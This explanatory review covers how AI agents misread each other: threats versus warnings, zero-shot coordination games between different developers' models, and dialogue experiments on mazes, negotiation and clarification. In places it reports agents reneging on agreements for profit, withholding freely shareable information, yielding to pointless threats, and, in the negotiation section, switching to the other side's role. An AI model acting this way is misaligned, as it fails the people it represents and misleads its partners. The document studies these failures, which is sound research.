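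When the harm would come from a third party, the speaker is usually giving a warning. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* gives the example "The vicar will be devastated if you do not do this". But the message may be a threat if the speaker can influence what the third party does. A sales agent that writes "The regulator will fine you if this arrives late" may intend to report the delay itself, but only if the customer refuses its terms. The definition in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* also covers speakers who would intentionally allow a harm to occur. Under that definition, a firm is making a threat if it could restrain a partner from retaliating but says it won't unless it gets its way.

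A veiled threat is worded as a warning or advice. In Walton's example, a known gangster tells a shopkeeper to pay protection money because the neighbourhood is dangerous and the last man who didn't pay had his store looted. The gangster never says he would cause the damage, but the shopkeeper infers it from knowing who is speaking. An agent without that knowledge could classify the message as helpful advice. An agent whose records wrongly mark an honest neighbour as suspicious could also mistake that neighbour's remark about burglaries for a threat.

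Schiller points out that a speaker who leaves part of a threat unsaid can later deny it. A friend who dislikes the group's choice of film and says "I'm going home" can later claim to have left the oven on. Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish threats from warnings either. "If you come any closer, I'm going to zap you" may be a threat from someone with a weapon or a warning from someone whose sweater is full of static electricity. In *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act*, Christensen (2019) proposes conditions for recognising vague threats in criminal cases, based mainly on the attempt to intimidate a victim.

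A bluff is still a threat, because the speaker means to appear committed. Schiller notes that, similarly, a "true threat" under American law does not require an intention to carry it out. A speaker can abuse a warning in a corresponding way by lying about the facts. The receiver can sometimes check a doubtful warning, for instance by asking for the chain's stock figures, but refusing may be the only way to expose a bluff.

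Two agents may also disagree about what counts as harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that threats and offers are usually distinguished by a baseline, which Nozick described as the normal or expected course of events. Refusing a threat leaves the hearer worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. If a supplier writes "We will extend credit if you order by Friday", a buyer whose records list standing credit may see a threat to withdraw it, while a buyer that has always paid in advance sees an offer. Agents with different records are especially prone to this misreading because it can happen even when both understand every word.

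What usually happens is sometimes the wrong baseline for telling a threat from an offer. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to spare him a beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with how the slave is usually treated, but plainly a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. An agent that learns what is normal only from past transactions would miss the difference.

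### The receiver's choice

A receiver often has to answer before it knows which kind of message it has. The table gives invented costs for each combination.

| | The message is a warning | The message is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver complies | 2 | 8 |
| The receiver refuses | 10 | 4 (expected) |

Complying with a warning takes a little trouble, while ignoring it brings the full harm. An agent that gives in to a threat loses more than the original demand, because giving in invites further demands. Refusing has an expected loss of only 4, since the sender may not carry out the threat.

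If *p* is the probability that the message is a threat, the expected loss from complying is 2(1 − *p*) + 8*p* = 2 + 6*p*, and the expected loss from refusing is 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 10 − 6*p*. Complying has the lower expected loss when *p* is below 2/3. The threshold is above one half because refusing a true warning adds 8 to the loss, while complying with a threat adds only 4.

A receiver that is quick to see threats will therefore ignore true warnings and suffer large losses. Suppose that 80 of 100 messages are warnings and 20 are threats. A receiver that always tells them apart loses 240 in total, and one that complies with everything loses 320. A receiver that recognises every threat but mistakes half the warnings for threats loses 560. If it misreads more than one warning in eight, it loses more than it would by complying with everything.

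The reply can also start a dispute, since the bakery chain could easily have mistaken the suspension of its credit for an unprovoked attack. Governments have also misread warnings before wars.

A receiver that mistakes threats for warnings loses 4 more than it needs to each time. Its losses may grow, because a sender that gets its way has a reason to threaten again, and other senders may copy it. If the receiver always complies, threats may eventually exceed two-thirds of the messages, and it would then lose less by refusing every message than by complying with every one.

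The table covers only complying and refusing, but a supplier can also offer a different remedy, such as borrowing flour from another customer. A chain that is only worried about its stocks should accept that, while one that is using the account as leverage will probably insist on its original demand. Asking the sender takes less effort, but a sender that disguised a threat as a warning will give the same explanation again. Mariners can put the word "warning" before a radio message, which prevents honest confusion but does not stop a sender from mislabelling a threat.

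### Whether language models can tell the difference

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether language models can distinguish warnings from threats. The closest is *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026), which assembled 21,764 messages, mainly from social media and synthetic examples, and asked models to sort them into explicit threats, implicit threats and non-threats. It has no separate class for warnings, and its definition of an implicit threat refers to a mild tone that may "deliver the warning".

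The six language models, all small or since superseded, erred in opposite directions. Llama 3.3 labelled about 68% of the harmless messages as threats. Phi-4 mislabelled only 14% of them, but it correctly labelled fewer than half of the implicit threats. Even 14% would be slightly too high in the example above, where the limit was one warning in eight, or 12.5%. The comparison is loose because many of the harmless messages were insults or slogans such as "lock her up!!", which models mistook for threats because they sounded hostile.

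Bruni and colleagues also had models identify who would do the harm, what they would do and to whom, before classifying the message. This doubled Phi-4's score on implicit threats, from 0.375 to 0.749 on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, but also raised the share of harmless messages that the model labelled as threats to about 21%. Another model, GPT-oss, did slightly worse overall. Identifying who would do the harm should help with warnings about third parties, but it would not help with Gunderson's dancer example, because the dancer himself steps on his partner's foot in both versions.

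Two other studies count threats in messages between models. In the negotiation experiments by Yao and colleagues, a language-model judge found threatening language in 68 of 2,880 rounds, or 2.4%. The researchers compared the judge's labels with human ones on 40 rounds, but a random sample of that size would contain about one threatening round, so the comparison is little evidence of how accurately the judge detects threats. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) examines model managers that allocate capital to model traders, and detects threats to take the money away with a fixed list of phrases that excludes trading advice and neutral announcements. The list would very likely miss the gangster's remarks, and the study acknowledges that it may miss threats in other wording and that nobody has validated it against human judgment.

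Older models sometimes responded to the form of a threat, whether or not the threatened harm mattered. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios with several versions of a threat, including pointless ones such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the user ends a campaign. In preliminary runs with models from 2024 or earlier, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, until the researchers added instructions against it. They suspect that pointless threats are rare in training data, where a character who makes a strange threat usually has a reason to expect it to work.

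In the same experiments, the researchers wanted agents to treat a threat to burn money like any other threat, without changing how they behaved when money might burn for other reasons. They checked this on 1,216 further scenarios, some of which used the word "threatening" about things like bush fires. When a model first decided in a separate step whether it faced such a threat, its behaviour in these scenarios changed by no more than about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The models could apparently distinguish most ordinary losses from threats. But a message in which the speaker describes its own future action is harder to classify than a bush fire.

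A direct test of whether a model can tell warnings from threats would have to keep the sentence the same and change the circumstances. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) uses this design for other speech acts. Its 240 items form pairs in which the same sentence is a plain statement in one context and, for example, a promise in the other, as when a mother tells her daughter that there will be steak for dinner. *DRInQ* (2026), a benchmark of implied meaning in questions, puts "warn" and "threaten" in the same class as "promise" and "offer", so a score for choosing the right class would not show whether a model confuses warnings with threats. A paired test could present "we will buy elsewhere" as a warning from a chain with empty stockrooms and as a threat from a chain with full ones that wants a discount. It should report warnings mistaken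 for threats separately from threats mistaken for warnings, since a model could score well overall by calling nearly everything a warning.

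## Experiments on conventions between independently built language models

In zero-shot coordination, agents built by different people have to cooperate the first time they meet, without communicating beforehand or retraining afterwards. Their designers may agree on a general method, but not on a code for the particular task. Researchers usually compare an agent's score when paired with a copy of itself (self-play) with its score when paired with an independently built partner (cross-play). A much lower cross-play score suggests that the agent relies on a private convention.

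Many published cross-play scores come from separate runs of a single method or model. Only pairings of different models test heterogeneous agents directly.

### The Cat and Dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Cat and Dog game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to name the animal. Alice can switch a lamp on or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game for a small reward. Alice and Bob receive the same score.

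| Alice | Bob | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Signals with the lamp | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Signals with the lamp | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Signals with the lamp | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

A lit lamp can mean "cat" or "dog", and both codes work equally well. If Bob shares Alice's code with probability *p* and always guesses, signalling earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points. This exceeds the 5 points from removing the wall only when *p* is above 0.75. Two strangers with no reason to favour either code have a *p* of 0.5, so signalling earns them nothing on average. Once Alice has signalled, Bob should guess if *p* is above 0.525, because declining to guess earns 0.5 points. When *p* is between 0.525 and 0.75, Alice should therefore remove the wall, but if she signals anyway,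 Bob should guess.

In the 2021 experiment, ten agents trained separately by self-play all used the lamp. About half the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10. Off-belief learning, the method the researchers proposed, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. Under that assumption, a lit lamp carries no information, but removing the wall still lets Bob see the animal. Agents trained this way removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner.

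### Two "natural" codes

In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues tested language models on this game and others. They told the models that independently developed partners would play the other role, and asked them to aim for a high cross-play score. Some models played as text agents, choosing each action during the game, and others as code agents, writing a program in advance that could play either role.

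In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither code was inherently better and that signalling was risky. It then chose "on" for cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 saw the lit lamp, called "on" for dog the "natural convention" because a light resembles an active warning, and guessed dog without considering declining to guess. The pair scored −10.

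Gemini used its code consistently, so it could coordinate with itself. Most of the other models had no stable code. The researchers put each model in the same position 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw, while GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the lamp on for both animals, apparently relying on a shared understanding that the copies did not have.

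The wording of the game also affected the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often than in the original version, where they had nearly always done so. Qwen3-14B instead ended the game for 1 point more often, and did so even more when the researchers translated the instructions into German.

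Code agents often derived their codes from the order of words. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", and so matched "on" with cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as the digits 0 and 1, and so matched "off" with cat. Translation could produce a further mismatch, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically in German.

These programs averaged 9.75 in self-play but −0.51 with programs from other models. If every pair used the lamp, a score of −0.51 would correspond to a *p* of about 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. Separate programs by GPT-5.2 averaged 9.54 with one another and −3.03 with other models' programs, so in this case the difference between developers caused the low score. Claude Opus 4.5's separate programs showed the opposite pattern, averaging −7.50 with one another and 1.20 with other models' programs. Each model supplied only six programs, so the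 figures for individual models are rough.

### When words help and when they get in the way

Shared associations sometimes allowed programs from different models to coordinate. In a small card game with two equally good codes, most programs matched card 1 with action A and card 2 with action C. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, compared with the 8 they would have earned from a safe choice. In another version, only the opposite matching, card 1 with C and card 2 with A, could earn 10 every time. The average fell to 6.48 because some programs still matched the cards and actions in alphabetical order, while others chose the matching based on the payoffs.

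A similar conflict arose in a choice between two levers, one worth slightly more and the other marked with a big red arrow. The models would have coordinated if both had used the same rule, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

Agents can misread a literal message by looking for a hidden meaning. In a hinting game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to direct its partner, Grok 4.1 Fast, to a card marked 1C, and showed a 1C of its own. Grok sorted both hands alphabetically, noted that the hint was second in Claude's, and picked the second card in its own, 2A, instead of its 1C. Such failures were unusual, since text agents performed about as well as people in this game.

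In a reduced version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with limited hints, Gemini 3 Pro hinted at all the 1s in GPT-5.2's hand to point out a newly drawn card that was safe to play. The hint also covered an older 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would hint only at useful cards, a rule that many human players follow, and played the older one. The pair lost their only life as a result and scored zero. Both models understood which cards were 1s and disagreed only about what the hint implied.

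Hayler and colleagues also report high failure rates in seven of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2. Each model played with itself, so these rates do not measure misunderstanding between different developers' agents. The rates they call high range from 4% for Grok in one repeated signalling game to 53% in Cat and Dog. The researchers wanted rates near zero because the tasks were simple.

### Whether better models do better

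GPT-5 mini did worse in Cat and Dog when it reasoned more, averaging 3.23 at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning more often led the model to invent a shared convention. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores also fell, but the errors were too large to establish a trend.

Newer models benefited from more reasoning, though unevenly. Playing Alice, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so in 74% of trials at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11% of trials even at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B also did better than the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A model's general ability therefore poorly predicts whether it will recognise that no code exists.

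### Written principles in place of a shared code

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in their agents' instructions. The first version instructs an agent to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it is using, or whether the two players could swap roles. These instructions express in ordinary language much of what other-play does through training, without requiring a list of the game's symmetries.

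In Cat and Dog, sixteen pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged between −1 and 7 without the text. With it, every pairing scored exactly 5. Examples of successful play in other games were less reliable than the text and still left some pairings at −1. Each pairing played only five games, but a rule that produces the same safe choice every time needs fewer trials to show its effect. Code agents from different models also improved, from −0.51 to 4.46.

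The principles reduced failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, again with each model playing itself. They also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can learn a code in the early rounds and use it later. Without the principles, Grok averaged 95.8 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both models paid for the safe option in every round and scored 50. The failure rate fell to zero only because the researchers had set the failure threshold just below 50.

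Another task asks two players to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved from −150 to −16, since a collapse loses 1,000 points and waiting loses very few. In the card game where programs had successfully relied on the alphabet, the principles lowered the average score between different models from 9.53 to 7.10. The models had stopped using a code they shared, and their average fell below the safe score of 8.

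Hayler and colleagues would rather agents be too cautious than rely on brittle conventions. That seems right for a single transaction in which a mistake is expensive, but two firms that trade every week would lose a lot by never developing shorthand. They also leave the agent to judge whether a convention is arbitrary. Taken literally, that test would rule out most words, since a different sound could have carried the same meaning.

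The researchers also had a language model write and select principles. The resulting text was about a third as long as the first version and advised agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations. With this text, Grok 4.1 Fast scored better with itself than it had with the first version, and different models working together made modest gains. Neither text improved play in the reduced version of Hanabi.

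### Agents that practise before meeting a stranger

Later the same month, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Each of their agents had up to two hours to write a program, run it against itself and revise it. The researchers told the agents to aim for a high score with independently generated partners and warned them against private conventions. The finished program then played without consulting the model again. Each model produced six programs in separate sessions with differently worded instructions, and each pairing played 1,024 games.

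One of their tests was Overcooked V2, a cooking game for two players. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *OvercookedV2* after finding that agents failed in the original game mainly because they met situations they had not seen in training. In the new version, only one cook can see the recipe. Depending on the kitchen, that cook can give up 5 points to press a button that displays the recipe, hint at it by putting the first ingredient in a shared pot, or work out a code with the partner during play. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Gessler and colleagues concluded that such tasks needed new algorithms that adapt during play.

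Chirra and colleagues also used the full version of Hanabi, as well as Yokai, a card game in which players must remember cards and interpret how a partner moves them. The table gives cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method or model.

| Task | Best older method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, recipe button, simple kitchen | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Overcooked V2, demonstration, wide kitchen | 62 | 211 | 203 |
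| Overcooked V2, code formed during play, simple kitchen | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Overcooked V2, code formed during play, wide kitchen | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Hanabi | 24.4 | 19.4 | 19.5 |

The older methods often failed only when agents were paired with partners they hadn't trained with. In the simple kitchen where cooks have to form a code, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with separately trained ones. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 and 172. In Yokai with imperfect memory, both new models also beat the human average of 5.7, though that average comes from only 25 games.

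Programs from different model families also worked well together. In all the tested versions of Overcooked V2 and Yokai, they scored higher than the best older methods had between separate runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the highest-scoring pair, but some other pairs scored noticeably lower than each model did when paired with itself.

Some of the programs repair misunderstandings during play. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the informed cook leaves a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient its partner adds. The informed cook keeps signals that led to the right dish and tries another if nothing happens. The receiving cook treats a change of signal in the middle of cooking as a correction, and can set the unwanted dish aside. In a program by Claude Fable 5.1, the receiving cook compares 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they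 mean nothing, and revises them after deliveries. These routines perform what Clark and Brennan call grounding. They depend on quick evidence of what the partner understood, which the flour supplier's agent would not have had until the delivery went wrong.

### Following a convention given in writing

Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before they start. Chirra and colleagues gave their agents a written set of conventions that many players use, then paired the resulting programs with a bot that someone else had built to follow the same set. With the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's average score rose from 14.87 to 20.25, and GPT-6 Astra's from 12.09 to 19.98. The bot scores 21.05 when paired with itself, so the conventions closed most of the gap to that score. The best older method, which had no access to the conventions, scored 5.56.

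Following the document's conventions may not help when the partner does not follow them. With bots trained on records of human games, Fable's score fell slightly, from 19.34 to 18.17, while Astra's rose from 17.02 to 17.87. The conventions also help only agents that can apply them correctly, which weaker models could not do. Paired with itself, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.82 without the conventions and 1.54 with them. In a separate quiz, four stronger models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions but only 42% to 75% for applying them to examples.

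The researchers then used these programs to help train a neural network that also learned from self-play. The network scored about 24 with separately trained copies, close to the best older methods, and about 22 with the convention-following bot. An agent can evidently learn an agreed convention without losing the benefits of self-play.

### Why the two studies disagree

Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to both newer models and repeated revision. They tested this by asking three models for a program in a single response, as Hayler and colleagues had done. GPT-6 Astra's unrevised programs beat the best older method in every environment except Hanabi. Revision improved cross-play in 25 of 30 comparisons with the single-response programs. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 69 to 155 in the simple kitchen where cooks must form a code.

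Newer models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appear in both studies. They often signalled with a lamp whose meaning nobody had agreed on when they played Cat and Dog as text agents. The revised programs they wrote for Overcooked V2 coordinated well, even in kitchens where a button reveals the recipe for 5 points, much as removing the wall reveals the animal in Cat and Dog. Cat and Dog gives players one chance, but players in Overcooked V2 can see a mistake and try again. Writing a program also gives a model time to consider several possible partners before it meets one. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, built alternative partners to test its programs against.

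The studies still conflict on whether capability helps. Chirra and colleagues find that more capable models produce more compatible programs, while Hayler and colleagues find no reliable relationship in Cat and Dog. Nobody has reported how revised programs, or text agents based on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, perform in that game. Shashank Reddy Chirra and Jakob Foerster worked on both studies, so different definitions of coordination probably don't explain the disagreement. An agent that answers messages as they arrive is more like a text agent than like a program with two hours of preparation, so the less encouraging results are more relevant to the flour trade.

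Familiarity with the games may also have helped. In a test of prior knowledge, both Claude models could name all six Overcooked V2 kitchens. But GPT-6 Astra could name none and still outperformed the older methods, and the agents also did well in two new kitchens. Models from different companies may still share many associations because they learned from similar text. Those associations would help them in the game's kitchens, but a supplier's agent would not learn from them what a particular bakery means by "unit".

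Developers' aims also matter. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, more capable models scored higher with their own copies, but their scores dropped more with other runs. The ability that helps a model prepare for unfamiliar partners also helps it build a better private code. A firm that tests its agents only against one another could therefore make them harder for outsiders to understand.

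### What shared-interest games leave out

All of these experiments are cooperative, so no player gains by misleading its partner. Bob may doubt what Alice's lamp means, but he has no reason to suspect her of misleading him. If they were rivals, *p* would have to be the probability that he knows her code and that she is using it honestly. The safe option would change too, because removing the wall could give a competitor valuable information. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues leave games with opposed or mixed interests to future work.

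Repair is also easier when both sides gain from it. A cook can accept every changed signal as a correction, but a negotiator who did so would let the other side change its position after seeing the response. Rivals may also keep a signal vague on purpose or refuse to explain it. Players in these games cannot threaten or retaliate, so a misread lamp leads to a 10-point loss and the end of the episode. The failures in Cat and Dog show that agents can misread each other without any conflict of interest, but not how often rivals would do so or how a rival would respond.

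## Experiments on dialogue between different language models

In Cat and Dog, Alice has no way to tell Bob what her lamp means. Agents that write to each other in ordinary language can define their terms, ask questions and correct mistakes. Conversation usually improves their results, but they often leave out the definition or question that would have prevented a misreading.

### A maze split between two agents

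*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, the strongest of them from 2025, on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. The researchers prescribed no message format, because they doubt that developers can settle a protocol in advance for every situation.

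Two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other in one conversation because the first agent wrote positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. The cell to the right of the start was open, and the cell below it was a wall. The first agent proposed moving right, to (1,2). The second agent's map showed the wall in row 2, column 1, which it also wrote as (1,2), so it replied that a wall blocked the move and suggested going down. The first agent, which had wrongly listed the hidden cell below as open, apologised and agreed to move down, into the wall.

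The first agent's map showed the cell to the right as open. Both maps were copies of the same maze, so a cell could not be open on one and blocked on the other. The contradiction was a sign that the agents were using different notations, but neither asked about it. Both agents were copies of the same model, so a difference in training cannot explain the error.

To score each conversation, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to extract the agreed route, tested the route under many coordinate systems, and kept the most favourable result. The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the shortest distance from start to goal and *b* is the distance left from the last valid position. A pair scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0.5 for getting halfway.

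Half the models solved the complete maze almost perfectly alone. About a third did worse when one agent had to combine the two half-maps, but nearly all did worse when two copies each held one half. GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, yet two copies of it averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in 1% of conversations. Two copies of o3 averaged 0.88. GPT-5 was the main exception, averaging 0.99. Its few recorded failures came from notation the grading software did not recognise.

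*The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026) separated the two possible causes of such a drop in tests of eleven models. A single agent that received both partial views kept 93% to 99% of the score it earned with complete information. Splitting the views between two copies of the agent caused 80% to 86% of the total loss. Changing the prompt recovered a substantial part of this loss, so the models were evidently able to do better.

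Davidson and colleagues trace part of the difference between o3 and GPT-4.1 mini to their opening messages. o3 wrote out every row of its map, explained that coordinates were in the order (row, column) with row 0 and column 0 at the top left, and asked about the hidden cells next to the start. GPT-4.1 mini described only the cells around its starting position. When the two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's step-by-step style and did not write out its whole map.

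The researchers then had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took its place. This substantially raised the score, although o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have planned the route. The same method worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The later o3 joined the weaker models' conversation, the less it helped.

Across 53 pairings of models, pairs that confirmed the start and goal, exchanged their maps and merged them tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models do more of this and are also better at mazes, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that these steps help. The experiment with o3's opening is better evidence, because only the start of the conversation changed.

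### Negotiating over shared resources

Unlike the two agents in a maze, which want the same thing, the agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment have partly conflicting goals. Each agent has private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points, and both buy from the same limited supply. They send up to five messages each and then place their orders simultaneously. If the combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither agent earns anything in that round. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information.

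When goals conflicted most, pairs that could not talk earned 18.0% of the best possible joint reward, while pairs that could talk earned 63.2%. When goals were fully compatible, talking raised the share from 56.8% to 87.2%. The messages were not binding, but both agents lost everything if their orders collided, so each had a reason to be informative. The games without talking used only same-model pairs, so they do not show how much talking helps pairs of different models.

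In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) tested small models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the players could send one-sentence messages, most models' average cooperation rates fluctuated less from round to round. This measure does not show whether the players understood each other.

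Yao and colleagues identify four ways in which grounding failed in the resource game. Some pairs lacked a shared history because the researchers had reset one agent's memory between rounds. Others stuck to an early proposal and reused 29% of their workable but inferior plans unchanged. Some split a resource equally although their projects needed different amounts. Others lost track of what they had agreed. In 41.7% of rounds where orders exceeded supply, a language-model judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement.

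Only the last failure resembles a semantic mismatch, and even there the agents had often understood the agreement. Sometimes the agent that proposed a split recalculated its order and ignored its own proposal. In other cases, the proposer noticed a more profitable order after its partner had accepted. That could be ordinary opportunism, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully separated the two.

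In a further 120 games, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the judge found mistaken beliefs about the other side fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but this recovered only part of the lost joint reward, which rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. The pairs found the best joint plan no more often than before, and they abandoned agreements almost as often, in 13.8% of rounds compared with 14.8%. The judge's labels matched human ones only moderately well, but the contrast between the two results is large.

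Other studies find that many failures in conversation have causes besides misreading. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), several widely used models understood the task but withheld information they could have shared without any loss to themselves. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 456 records in which agents communicated or deliberated badly. In 98 of them, the agents had different interpretations of the task, its terms or the required answer. More often, an agent contributed little, or agents accepted weak reasoning without challenging it.

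### Asking questions and reusing the answers

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for clarification when they need it. A model builds structures from coloured blocks, following instructions from two scripted speakers, Pia and Lisa. Both sometimes leave out a colour or a number. The natural inference is that the missing detail matches the structure just built. This is always right for Pia but in only 4 of 12 such instructions for Lisa. After each structure, the model learns what the speaker wanted.

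A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Asking a question deducts 5 points and always gets a correct answer. These payoffs match those for signalling and removing the wall in Cat and Dog, so the model should ask whenever its inference is less than 75% likely to be right. The table compares three models with an ideal builder that already knows both speakers.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
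|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal builder | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

No model's rate of asking questions depended much on the speaker. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, while Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, including Pia's. In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence after each structure. GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence in Lisa's incomplete instructions more than the other two models did, so it apparently detected the problem, but it never asked her anything. In an earlier version of the task, people who asked any questions did so in 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, although they received no answers.

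Agents also need to remember what they have settled by asking a question. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), one partner described 12 similar-looking baskets so that the other could put them in order. The same partners repeated the task four times. Human pairs began at 80% accuracy and ended above 90%, while using fewer and fewer words. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", a name they both understood but an outsider would not.

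Accuracy between two copies of GPT-5.2 began at 92% and fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people did in the first round and did not become briefer in later rounds. The copy placing the baskets usually repeated each description in full, but sometimes still chose the wrong basket. Repeating a description shows that the receiver got the words, but it shows a shared meaning only if the receiver also picks the right object. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by roughly 15 points per round. Most of the people asked few questions, and those who did tended to give up quickly.

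The researchers had turned off GPT-5.2's extended reasoning in these trials to keep its replies fast. With reasoning on, pairs reached 92% to 100% accuracy in the fourth round. Zeng and colleagues still see no sign of common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily. At most two runs per setting are too few to show whether reasoning solves the problem, but turning it off may partly explain the decline.

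*GPTNT* (2026) tested models on a task based on a game in which one player defuses a bomb with another's guidance. On average, models spent more of the game communicating when their partner was a different model. But *AgentWorld* (2026), which tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek R1-70B, found that models that communicated more did not collaborate better.

Advice on how to repair a conversation can help agents work together. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents, using a 2024 model, four kinds of puzzle in which each agent had different information or tools. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles, and often failed because they repeated an approach that had not worked. With an added instruction for each common type of failure, they solved 70.5% of 200 further puzzles.

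### Agents that take on their partner's role

Agents can adapt too much to a partner. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. In some conversations, an agent began to speak and decide as if it were on the other side. In one, an agent booking a room for a customer started to talk like the hotel and put together a package, and the hotel's agent accepted it without mentioning the reversal.

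How often agents changed sides varied greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 64% to 73% of completed negotiations, depending on the type of business, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in industrial supplies to 58% in car sales. Agents changed sides after seven or eight turns on average, and customer agents did so more often than sellers. A GPT-4o judge identified these cases and agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time.

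An agent in this state may understand every word and still mislead its partner. If the customer's agent says "the package includes breakfast", the hotel's agent will take it as a customer's request, though it is worded as a hotel's offer. The hotel's agent then misunderstands whose interests the message represents, which it needs to know to judge the message's force and credibility. Such errors are easy to miss because 93% of the negotiations ended in a completed transaction.

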